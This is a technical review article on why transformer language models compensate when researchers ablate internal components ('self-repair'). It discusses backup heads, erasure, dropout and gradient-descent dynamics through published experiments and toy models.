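# Why language models develop self-repair during training

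## What self-repair is and why it needs an explanation

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained language model to partly compensate when researchers switch off one of its internal parts. Parts that come later in the computation often change their output, so the prediction suffers less than the missing part's own contribution would suggest. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, including one whose developers never switched anything off during training.

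Self-repair matters to interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A standard experiment in the field is to remove part of a network and observe what changes. If other parts compensate for the missing one, an important part will look minor. Self-repair is also puzzling because nobody removes parts from a model in ordinary use, so it is not obvious why training would produce a network that compensates for their removal.

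### How a transformer builds a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

The layers of a transformer connect through the *residual stream*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the running sum of vectors at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in neurons and heads whose output looked like the negative of their input.

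Two kinds of layer add to the stream. An attention layer consists of parallel *attention heads*, each of which carries information from some token positions to others. A head "attends" to a token to the extent that it draws on that token's vector. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. A *component* is anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

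After the last layer, the model rescales the sum (normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Because the stream is a sum, the logit of any token is very nearly a sum too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write it out. If C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on are the outputs of the components at some position, and the rescaling factor stays fixed, then

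logit of the correct token = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + w·C₃ + … + b

where w is a vector that belongs to the correct token and b is a constant. Each term is one component's contribution. The rescaling factor is the complication. It depends on the length of the whole summed vector, so taking one component away slightly changes the weight of all the others.

### Measuring the effect of removing a part

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what changes. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on some unrelated text (resample ablation). Zeros are the crudest choice because they remove the average output, which later components may depend on.

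Two quantities describe how much a component matters to a prediction. Its *direct effect* is the term w·C in the sum above, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit with all other components held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it change in response.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. Ablation takes away the component's own contribution, and it also deprives later components of information they may depend on. Often the reverse happens, and self-repair is the name for the gap. Rushing and Nanda define it as

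self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

For example, a head might have a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating it with unrelated text brings that effect close to zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else in the model changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere in the model have restored three fifths of the head's original direct effect.

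The quantity can also be negative for a head with a positive direct effect. This means the logit dropped by more than the head's own contribution, because later components worked worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda treat this as downstream breakage, separate from repair.

### The first observations

The first clear case of self-repair came from a study of one grammatical task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They called this task *indirect object identification*, or IOI, and measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model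 preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced this performance to 26 heads. Three of them, the *name-mover heads*, do the last step by attending to the right name and copying it to the output, which raises its logit. In a separate test of copying, each of the three put the name it was given among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the *negative name movers*, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

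Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected performance on the task to collapse. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors, and they labelled the eight strongest of these *backup name-mover heads*. Four of the eight attend and copy much as the name movers do, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two follow the repeated name. They describe the cut-off for membership as arbitrary. The negative name movers also pushed against the right name less than before, and one of them began to support it.

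*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same circuit again and found a somewhat larger but still modest loss, with the margin between the names falling by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals, so the backups matter far more once the name movers are gone.

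In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in a larger model and on a different kind of text. Their model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers and followed the design of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one that names the baseball player Honus Wagner and stops before naming his sport. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

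When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that had strongly supported this token, a later attention layer often increased its own support. In the examples they show, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, though they concede that the comparison is loose, since the model still performs worse on average. In the intact model, the late MLP layers lower the favoured token's logit, partly cancelling what attention layers have written. They call this *erasure*, and removing the attention layer weakened it.

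To measure the response, they added up the changes in direct effect across all layers after the ablated one and compared the total with the direct effect that had been lost. The relation was nearly linear in the middle of the network, where the combined response restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was tightest at layer 23, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance. But almost all of the response at that depth came from MLP layers erasing less, so the 92% figure is little evidence that heads take over the work of an ablated layer. Attention layers played the larger part when the ablation came earlier in the network. The relation broke down near both ends because early layers have almost no direct effect to lose and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

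Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda addressed both limitations by ablating one head at a time on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the text collection it was trained on. Since each head contributes much on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

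Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every family, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between how much they contributed and how much removing them hurt the prediction. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair, although only the final normalisation follows them in that model. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all this.

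Another limitation, which they point out, is that their method detects only the repair of direct effects. Much of what heads do is prepare information for other heads, and the method would miss repair of that work. Their informal impression was that some of the most basic heads, such as those that carry information from the previous token, are not repaired.

### Redundancy, compensation and released erasure

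"The model coped with the loss" can describe three different situations.

One is *passive redundancy*, in which several components do the same work at once, so removing one does little harm even though the others do not change. Suppose five heads each add 0.4 to the logit of "Mary". Removing one lowers the logit by 0.4, which is exactly that head's direct effect, so self-repair is zero by the formula. "Mary" may still be the top prediction by a wide margin, and someone who looked only at the model's answers would conclude that it had repaired itself.

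In *active compensation*, a later component changes its output because an earlier one is missing, and so supplies some of what has been lost. In *released erasure*, a later component had been cancelling part of what the earlier one wrote, and the cancelling disappears along with its target. McGrath and colleagues separate these two with a toy model. Let u be the input, let an early component pass it on unchanged, so that x = u, and let the output be

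y = x + f(x, u)

where f stands for a later component. They then ask which functions f would leave y unchanged when somebody sets x to zero. Erasure is one answer: f = −x. The later component always cancels the earlier one, so y is zero before the ablation and zero after it. The other answer, which they label self-repair, is a switch: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later component stays silent while the earlier one works and replaces it when it fails, so y equals u in both cases.

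In practice, erasure is partial, and partial erasure produces a positive score on the formula. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds some amount to a logit and a later one removes 0.7 of it. If that amount is 1, the pair contributes 0.3. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by 0.3. Since the early component's direct effect was 1, the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, even though no component has taken over its role. To distinguish this case from active compensation, one has to look at the later component in the intact model, where an eraser lowers the logit and an idle backup doesn't change it.

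Measured repair usually combines several effects. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separates them on the IOI task. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker *copy suppression*, a form of erasure in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text. The net change in all remaining heads and MLP layers contributed another 0.51, and the final normalisation accounted for the rest, about 0.14. The 0.51 is not an upper bound on any particular mechanism's contribution, because it nets increases against decreases, and some of it may come from MLP neurons that erase less.

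Gupta and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. With the lost contribution set at 0.5 logits in each model, the 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored about 0.12. On this task, at least, repair decreases as models get larger, which is hard to reconcile with any account that treats it as a skill that better models should have more of.

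Researchers now dispute whether anything in a language model behaves like the switch in the toy model. An ordinary ablation only compares the model with and without a component, and two measurements can't show whether the change between them is sudden or gradual. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the early component's signal by degrees, from its natural strength down to zero and on to its reverse, and measured what later components contributed at each step. A switch would produce a jump, but they mostly found straight lines. Their main experiments used a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of the 81 later units they tested showed a reliable slope. On the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven supported the right name more as the signal weakened. Ahmad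 and colleagues conclude that the later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation only removes this opposition.

The straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch, but they are more compatible with backups than the conclusion suggests. If λ is the strength of the early signal, with λ = 1 in the intact model, then a head that contributes 1 − λ logits adds nothing in the intact model and a full logit when the signal is gone. That head would still be a backup, even though it fits the straight line perfectly. The slope shows that the response is gradual and that the connections behind it are always present, but the head's contribution at λ = 1 has to be measured separately.

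### Why the behaviour is puzzling

Developers train a language model by gradient descent. They measure how badly it predicts each next token in a text and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times over. Unless they deliberately disable parts of the model during training, the error always comes from the intact model. If a backup head had no influence on any prediction while the name movers worked, the training error would be the same with or without it, so gradient descent would do nothing to build or keep it. Its weights could have been used for something else. McGrath and colleagues likewise write that robustness to a kind of damage that never occurs in use "appears to be a waste of parameters".

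One way to approach the puzzle is through a scheme from the study of animal behaviour. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any trait. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, lists them under their current names: mechanism (how does the trait work?), ontogeny (how does it develop in the individual?), phylogeny (what is its evolutionary history?) and adaptive significance (how has it affected fitness?). Fever is one of Nesse's examples. Describing how the body detects an infection and raises its temperature explains the mechanism, but doesn't establish whether fever helps the patient. Tinbergen regarded the questions as complementary, and *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a paper on human evolution, adds that many apparent disagreements disappear once the two sides notice that they are answering different questions.

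Three of the questions carry over to self-repair. The question of mechanism is which components change after an ablation, and by how much. The question of development is how training gave those components the weights that make them respond. The question of function is whether responding to damage ever lowered the training error, leading gradient descent to favour it. Phylogeny has no close counterpart, since each model starts from random weights. Design choices, however, pass from one generation of models to the next.

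The distinction matters here because most of the evidence so far concerns mechanism. For example, late MLP layers erase less after an ablation, which helps explain how repair works but not why it developed. Training may have selected for robustness, or erasure may have some other use and repair may be a side effect. Repair may also have been useful during training even if it has no use in the finished model, a possibility that McGrath and colleagues raise.

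Researchers have proposed or hinted at six kinds of explanation:

- Dropout, the practice of setting randomly chosen activations to zero during training, rewards a model for predicting well with parts missing, and Wang and colleagues guessed that this produced the backup heads.
- Gradient descent may produce overlapping components without any deliberate noise, perhaps because, as McGrath and colleagues conjecture, its own updates occasionally break a component and so create a "natural dropout".
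- The residual architecture lets information reach the output along many short paths, most of which survive the loss of any one layer.
- Each layer may treat the residual stream as a draft prediction and reduce its remaining error, in which case a later layer will do whatever an earlier one left undone; Rushing and Nanda call this the *iterative inference* hypothesis.
- Training punishes confident mistakes heavily, so late components may learn to hold strong predictions down, and they hold them down less when an ablation has already weakened the prediction.
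- Repair may serve no purpose at all and be a side effect, either of components that balance each other imprecisely or of the unnatural internal states that ablation creates.

Several of these explanations could be true together, since some concern how self-repair develops and others how it works. But they conflict on points that experiments can settle. If dropout is the cause, models trained without it should show little repair. If training built the backup components as reserves, they should be inactive on ordinary text, whereas the error-correcting and calibration explanations require them to be regularly active. If self-repair is a by-product of ordinary computation, it should appear along with the components that produce it. If it comes from reserves, it should appear later, since a reserve could form only after the component it backs up.

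## Dropout as the cause

Dropout would reward a model for compensating for missing parts, which ordinary training does not do. Some parts of the model are almost always disabled during training with dropout, so any weights that limit the damage lower the error.

### How dropout works

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidents of its training data and do worse on new data. For each training example, their procedure runs as follows:

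1. Set each hidden unit (a neuron between input and output) to zero with probability 0.5.
2. Compute the prediction and its error with the units that remain.
3. Adjust the weights of those units to reduce the error.
4. Restore all units and draw a new random set for the next example.

After training, every unit stays on, so each receives input from about twice as many others as before. Hinton and colleagues halve the outgoing weights to compensate. On MNIST, a benchmark with 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropping hidden units during training reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110.

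In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) attribute the improvement to reduced *co-adaptation*. In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts each unit given what all the others are doing, so a unit may end up correcting the mistakes of particular other units. These corrections fit the training data but often fail on new data. Dropout makes the other units unreliable, so it favours units that are useful on their own. To check this, they trained two small networks to compress and reconstruct images of digits, one with dropout and one without. The two had similar reconstruction errors. Single units in the network trained with dropout detected edges, strokes and spots, while those in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful.

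A network could in principle protect itself by making many copies of each unit. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a poor defence, just as repeating a message is an inefficient way to get it through a noisy channel, and they expect units to differ from one another. Hinton and colleagues draw a parallel with a theory of sexual reproduction, which holds that constantly reshuffling genes favours organisms that achieve a function "in multiple alternative ways".

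When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, eight other heads with rather different behaviours took over. They hypothesised that dropout was responsible, since it would have left the model "optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". They thought gradient descent was unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, although they allowed that parts could look redundant on a narrow task. They did not test the dropout hypothesis and wrote that the origin of the effect needed more work.

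The co-adaptation argument alone doesn't quite predict backup heads. It implies that dropout favours parts that do useful work whatever their partners do, which would produce passive redundancy. But a backup head's contribution depends on its partners, and increases when the name movers are missing. To explain how dropout could produce active compensation, the argument must also include the fact that layers run in sequence and later ones can read what earlier ones wrote.

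### A two-layer model with noise

The following model is an illustration, not a result from the literature. The correct output is 1. Layer 1 writes a number a to the residual stream. Layer 2 reads layer 1's output and writes c + d·(layer 1's output), so c is what layer 2 writes when layer 1's output is zero, and d is how much layer 2's output changes per unit of layer 1's output. The intact model outputs a + c + da.

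Ablating layer 1 leaves only c, so the output changes by −a − ad. Layer 1's direct effect changes by −a. Self-repair is the difference, −ad.

Now suppose that during training each layer drops out independently with probability p and then writes nothing, and that nothing rescales the output to make up for it. There are four cases:

- Both layers run, with probability (1−p)², and the squared error is (a + c + da − 1)².
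- Only layer 2 runs, with probability p(1−p), and the squared error is (c − 1)².
- Only layer 1 runs, with probability p(1−p), and the squared error is (a − 1)².
- Neither runs, with probability p², and the squared error is 1.

Training minimises the average over these cases:

expected error = (1−p)²(a + c + da − 1)² + p(1−p)(c − 1)² + p(1−p)(a − 1)² + p²

The last term is constant. The other three are squares, so none can be negative, and for any p strictly between 0 and 1, exactly one solution makes all three zero. The second term requires c = 1 and the third requires a = 1. The first then becomes (1 + d)², which requires d = −1. Self-repair is −ad = 1, so layer 2 makes up for the whole loss.

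The values of a and c fit the co-adaptation argument, since each layer can now produce the answer alone. Without d = −1, the two layers together would output 2. Layer 2 writes 1 − 1 = 0 in the intact model and 1 without layer 1. It is an idle backup whose response grows in proportion to how much of layer 1's output is lost, so it would also produce the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

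Without noise, p = 0 and only the first term remains. Any combination with a + c + da = 1 then has zero error, and the amount of repair can vary freely:

| a, c, d | Intact output | Output without layer 1 | Self-repair | Expected error at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (layer 1 does everything) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 (the layers share the work) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 1, 1, −1 (layer 2 is a backup) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
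| 1, −1, 1 (layer 2 depends on layer 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.370 |

Without noise, setting a = 1, c = s, d = −s gives the correct output and self-repair of exactly s for any number s, so the training error doesn't determine the amount of repair. Adding noise makes full repair the only optimum. A model trained without dropout may still repair itself, for example because its first layer overshoots and its second corrects the excess, but this solution has no lower training error than one without repair. Finding repair in such a model would show that dropout isn't necessary for it, but dropout could still strengthen repair in models trained with it.

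The result also depends on layer 2 being able to read layer 1's output. Two heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so d must be zero. The best solution under noise is then a = c = 1/(2−p), or about 0.53 each at p = 0.1, and neither head changes its output when the other is dropped. Dropout should therefore produce passive redundancy within a layer and active compensation between layers.

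### How closely ordinary dropout resembles an ablation

Ordinary dropout in a transformer zeroes scattered entries in the vectors that components produce, and often scattered attention weights, the numbers that set how much a head draws on each token. It doesn't remove whole layers, as the toy model does, or whole heads, as the experiments on GPT-2 small did. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) calls the scattered kind unstructured dropout and notes that the original 2017 transformer used a rate of 0.1.

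Each attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per token. Dropout applied to those numbers at a rate of 0.1 would remove six or seven of them on average. The chance of removing all 64 at once is 1 in 10⁶⁴, so this kind of dropout would never produce anything like an ablated head during training.

Scattered noise can still favour repair, as an extension of the toy model shows. Let each layer's output be the sum of k equal entries. Dropout zeroes each entry with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1−p), a common variant that Srivastava and colleagues describe, which keeps the average output constant. The output then fluctuates around its normal value with a relative variance of v = p/((1−p)k). The expected error has a single minimum:

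a = c = 1/(1+v), d = −1/(1+v), self-repair = 1/(1+v)²

For k = 1, this is the earlier whole-layer dropout with rescaling added. At p = 0.1, a is 0.9 and self-repair is 0.81, so layer 2 restores 90% of what layer 1 contributed. For k = 64, repair is nearly complete because layer 2 can read the error in layer 1's output and cancel it. Layer 2 responds the same way when that output is missing entirely.

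The incentive to build the backup is far weaker, however. Compared with leaving everything to layer 1, the backup lowers the expected error by about 0.10 when k = 1 and by about 0.0017 when k = 64, nearly 60 times less. A real network can also protect against scattered noise more easily by spreading each contribution over more entries, so that the fluctuations average out. Its later layers are needed for other computations too, so such a small reduction in error may not justify the weights the backup would use.

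Dropout on attention weights is closer to an ablation. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers place 59% of their attention on the right name, on average. Zeroing that weight would remove most of what the head copies. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this would happen to a given name mover one time in ten, which would put substantial pressure on the model to develop another head that can take over. But all three name movers would fail together only one time in a thousand, and the backup heads were discovered by ablating all three. If attention dropout explains the backup heads, they probably developed to compensate when a single name mover failed.

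### Removing whole heads and layers during training

Structured dropout removes complete units during training, so it tests more directly whether such noise produces tolerance of ablation. It began in image recognition. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) randomly skipped blocks of layers while training residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running sum, much as in a transformer. They rarely skipped blocks near the input but skipped the last block half the time, so that on average about 40 of 54 blocks were active. The error fell from 6.41% to 5.25% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but rose slightly, from 21.78% to 21.98%, on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They wanted faster training and better accuracy, and these errors were measured with every block active. The results therefore show that a network can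 train well with blocks missing, but not how well it runs without them afterwards.

In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) tested removing layers from a trained language model. Their method, LayerDrop, skips each transformer layer with probability 0.2 during training. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With all 16 layers, the model had a perplexity of 18.3 on test text, against 18.7 for the same design trained without LayerDrop. They then deleted every other layer. The remaining eight had a perplexity of 20.78 on separate validation text, and retraining them lowered it only to 20.56, so they already worked well without the deleted layers.

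Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same kind of cut. When Fan and colleagues removed many layers, models trained with a higher drop rate performed better. Even with LayerDrop, deleting consecutive layers did more harm than deleting alternate ones, and the first and last layers remained the most harmful to remove.

This contrast concerns heavy damage. A transformer may not need special training to withstand the loss of a single layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, in one test, deleting any one layer except the first barely raised perplexity. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) had already found that residual image networks tolerate lost layers without stochastic depth. Structured dropout thus extends a tolerance that these architectures already have to some degree.

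The form of dropout most relevant to backup heads is the kind that drops whole heads. In *Scheduled DropHead*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) trained English-to-German translation models with whole attention heads randomly dropped. They then removed the most important head in each layer, one at a time, and measured the loss in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. For heads that connect the German output to the English input, the average loss was 1.05 points with standard training, 0.79 with a constant rate of head dropout and 0.70 with a rate that was high at the beginning and end of training. For heads that operate within the English text, the losses were 0.47, 0.31 and 0.28.

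The standard model in this comparison had ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.3 in its feed-forward (MLP) layers. It still depended heavily on single heads, and dropping whole heads reduced that dependence by about a third. Zhou and colleagues also tried ordinary dropout inside the attention layers. It left translation quality unchanged at 28.7, while scheduled head dropout raised it to 29.4. The two kinds of dropout have different effects, so a result for one may not hold for the other. This weakens the case that ordinary dropout caused self-repair in GPT-2 small.

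These results also don't show self-repair, because Zhou and colleagues measured how much worse the translations became, which corresponds to a total effect, and not how much each head had contributed directly. Their explanation is that head dropout stops a few heads from dominating, and removing a head that contributes less does less damage. That would be passive redundancy, which the toy model also predicts for heads within one layer. The LayerDrop results don't settle the question either, because a model could keep working with half its layers whether later layers respond to the gaps or all layers do overlapping work.

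Elhoushi and colleagues reported the largest effect, but it is weaker evidence about repair than it seems. They trained Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 32 layers, on a further 52 billion tokens while skipping layers at random, with a probability that rose from zero at the first layer to 0.1 at the last. When they took predictions after layer 16, the retrained model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.12, compared with 1,900 for the original model. With all layers, the two models were almost equal, at 4.3 and 4.32. Stopping halfway still made the retrained model's answers to open questions much worse. On one benchmark, it got 4% right at layer 16 and 23% at layer 32.

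Most of that improvement may not come from dropout. The training also included an early-exit loss, which directly penalises bad predictions at intermediate layers. In separate runs on a smaller model, Elhoushi and colleagues found that predictions from the middle layer became drastically worse as ordinary training went on. The early-exit loss prevented this, whereas layer dropout only reduced the deterioration. Stopping at layer 16 also removes every later layer that could have compensated. In the toy model's terms, the experiment tests whether a is close to 1, meaning the early layers can produce an answer alone. It provides no evidence about d, which describes how later layers react to a missing earlier one.

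Training a model to tolerate missing layers can also make it perform worse. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) compared several training methods using the same amount of computing time and found that layer dropping had a consistently higher training loss than standard training for two types of language model, T5 and BERT. After 24 hours, T5 scored 38.0 on a test of following instructions with layer dropping, compared with 39.5 with standard training. BERT did about equally well on language tasks either way. In the toy model, a backup doesn't hurt performance because layer 2 has no other job, but in a real network it takes up capacity that could be used for something else.

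Ordinary dropout has become less common in pretraining, the first stage of training, where a language model learns from general text. Elhoushi and colleagues report that its use declined as datasets grew. Google pretrained PaLM without dropout and used a rate of 0.1 only for later training on small datasets, and the papers on GPT-3 and the first Llama models don't mention dropout. If self-repair depended on dropout, it should have become less common too, but it also occurs in at least one family of models trained without dropout.

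## Redundancy produced by gradient descent without dropout

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so ordinary training must be able to produce a response to damage. Training may accidentally disable components, which would have some of the effects of dropout. Or gradient descent may spread one function over several components even when none of them ever fails.

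### The natural dropout conjecture

McGrath and colleagues suggest that if gradient descent occasionally broke components, "a kind of 'natural dropout' would occur", which would help a network tolerate failing layers. They stress that this is conjecture and offer no evidence that components do break.

Several things could break a model's components during training. Each training step uses a small sample of text, so an update that reduces the error on that sample can damage a component that is important for other text. Large training runs also go through loss spikes, in which the error suddenly jumps and usually recovers. An attention head may also stop performing one function as it learns another.

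The conjecture works only if such failures are fairly common. In the two-layer model with dropout, a backup lowers the expected error by p(1−p). If a layer failed once in 1,000 steps, that reduction would be about a ninetieth of what it is at a dropout rate of 0.1.

Dropout leaves a component's weights alone and restores the component at the next step, whereas accidental damage from a bad update lasts until further updates fix it. Meanwhile, gradient descent adjusts whichever parts of the model can reduce the error. The damaged component may recover, or another may permanently replace it, but neither outcome gives the model a backup component.

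*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows one route permanently replacing another in a small network with two parallel routes from input to output, each four layers deep. When one route was disabled for the first 150 passes through the data, the other learned all the features. Disabling a route late in training didn't change what the network had learned. Networks with nonlinear units showed a similar pattern. The route was disabled for far longer than one bad update, so this is only a loose analogy to natural dropout. But it suggests that a single failure either permanently shifts a function to another component or has no lasting effect. Maintaining a backup that is quiet in normal operation would probably require repeated failures, with periods of normal operation in between.

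McGrath and colleagues also mention *superposition* as an alternative explanation, without developing it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the same space. The features then interfere with one another, and later components might learn to cancel the interference. Ablating an early component would therefore change what later components do, even though none of them is a backup. Superposition occurs when a network has more to represent than it has room for, so idle backups would take up scarce capacity. It therefore fits better with components that have several functions than with dedicated backups.

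### Two routes to the same output

The other possibility is that training produces copies without any failures. Whether it does depends on how gradient descent divides a job between components that could each do it. In the simplest case, the contributions of two routes, A and B, add up to the output. Let the correct output be 1 and the error ½(A + B − 1)², and let r = 1 − A − B be the part still missing. Suppose training follows *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

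The result depends on how many weights each route multiplies together and on whether training includes an *L2 penalty*, which adds a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the error. In plain gradient descent, this penalty is equivalent to *weight decay*, the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step.

With one weight per route, A and B are themselves the weights. Both grow at the rate r, so the difference A − B stays at its starting value. The penalty is proportional to A² + B², which is 1 if one route does everything and 0.5 if they share equally, so it favours an even split.

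Suppose each route has two weights, both equal to a in route A and both equal to b in route B, so that A = a² and B = b². Each weight grows in proportion to its size, a at the rate a·r and b at the rate b·r, so the ratio a/b stays constant. The penalty is proportional to 2a² + 2b² = 2(A + B), which is the same however the job is split between the routes.

With three weights per route, A = a³ and B = b³, and the weights grow at the rates a²·r and b²·r. The larger weight grows faster even in percentage terms, so the larger route pulls ahead. The quantity 1/a − 1/b stays constant. The penalty is proportional to 3(A^⅔ + B^⅔), which is 3 for a single route and about 3.8 for an even split, so it now favours specialisation.

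The table shows how training without a penalty ends if every weight in route A starts at 0.10 and every weight in route B at 0.09.

| Weights per route | What stays constant | Final A | Final B | Split with the lowest L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A − B | 0.505 | 0.495 | even |
| 2 | A/B | 0.55 | 0.45 | all equal |
| 3 | 1/a − 1/b | 0.90 | 0.10 | one route only |

In the three-weight case, if the weights start ten times smaller, route A ends up producing more than 99.9% of the output. Route B stops growing because route A has already removed the error.

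Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, derive the same behaviour for networks whose routes consist of whole weight matrices. In shallow networks the routes split the features arbitrarily, while in deep ones each feature tends to concentrate in one route. Their simulations show the same tendency in nonlinear networks. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the routes no longer differ randomly at the start of training, and they share every feature equally. Real networks have finite width, so small initial differences remain, and these are enough to push a deep network towards specialisation.

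The calculation above assumed that the weights within a route start out equal. If they start out unequal, even routes with two weights each can specialise. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) finds that such imbalances can leave one route producing the entire output.

Specialisation has a further cause when a network has many tasks. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks that must connect each of several kinds of input to each of several kinds of output. Each pairing could have its own route, or all pairings could share one. The shared route learns fastest because it receives updates from every task, leaving little error for the separate routes to reduce. Saxe and colleagues call this a race between pathways and describe the outcome as a bias towards "shared representations", meaning that many tasks use one route. This is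 close to the opposite of redundancy, where several routes do the same job.

The bias toward a shared route depends on the training conditions. In simulations with ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, the shared route reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the pairings, but only if the initial weights were small. When they were large, the random starting connections persisted and each kind of input kept its own representation.

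An attention head resembles the deeper cases more than the one-weight case, because what it copies depends on the product of two weight matrices and where it attends depends on the product of two more. If the theory carries over, slow training from small weights should tend to concentrate a job in one head instead of producing several equal copies. But the theory's models leave out nearly everything else about a transformer and assume very small gradient steps.

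### Large training steps and flat minima

With larger steps, the tendency can reverse. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show this by calculating the *sharpness* of each solution, which measures how quickly the error rises when the weights move slightly away from it. A solution with low sharpness is a *flat minimum*. For two routes with L weights each, their formula is

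sharpness = L·(A^(2−2/L) + B^(2−2/L))

If L is 20 and the correct output is 1, the sharpness is 20 for a single route and about 10.7 for an even split. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η. With a step size above 0.1, it therefore can't settle on the single-route solution, but the even split remains stable up to a step size of about 0.19.

Kim and Lee find that training with a large step size η has two phases. At first the dominant route grows faster than the other, as it does with small steps. As it approaches the correct output, the updates begin to overshoot, and the error oscillates instead of vanishing. These oscillations transfer strength from the dominant route to the other until the sharpness falls to 2/η. Kim and Lee observed the same two phases in a small nonlinear network with two three-layer routes. They leave multi-head attention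 to future work.

Updates repeatedly disturb the dominant route, which strengthens the weaker one, and this is the closest the theory comes to natural dropout. But both routes are still running when training ends, so the weaker one contributes to the normal output rather than serving as a backup. Weight decay opposes even this sharing when each route has three or more weights, because the L2 penalty is then lowest if one route produces the whole output. Which effect prevails in a real network depends on the step size, the strength of the decay and the starting weights.

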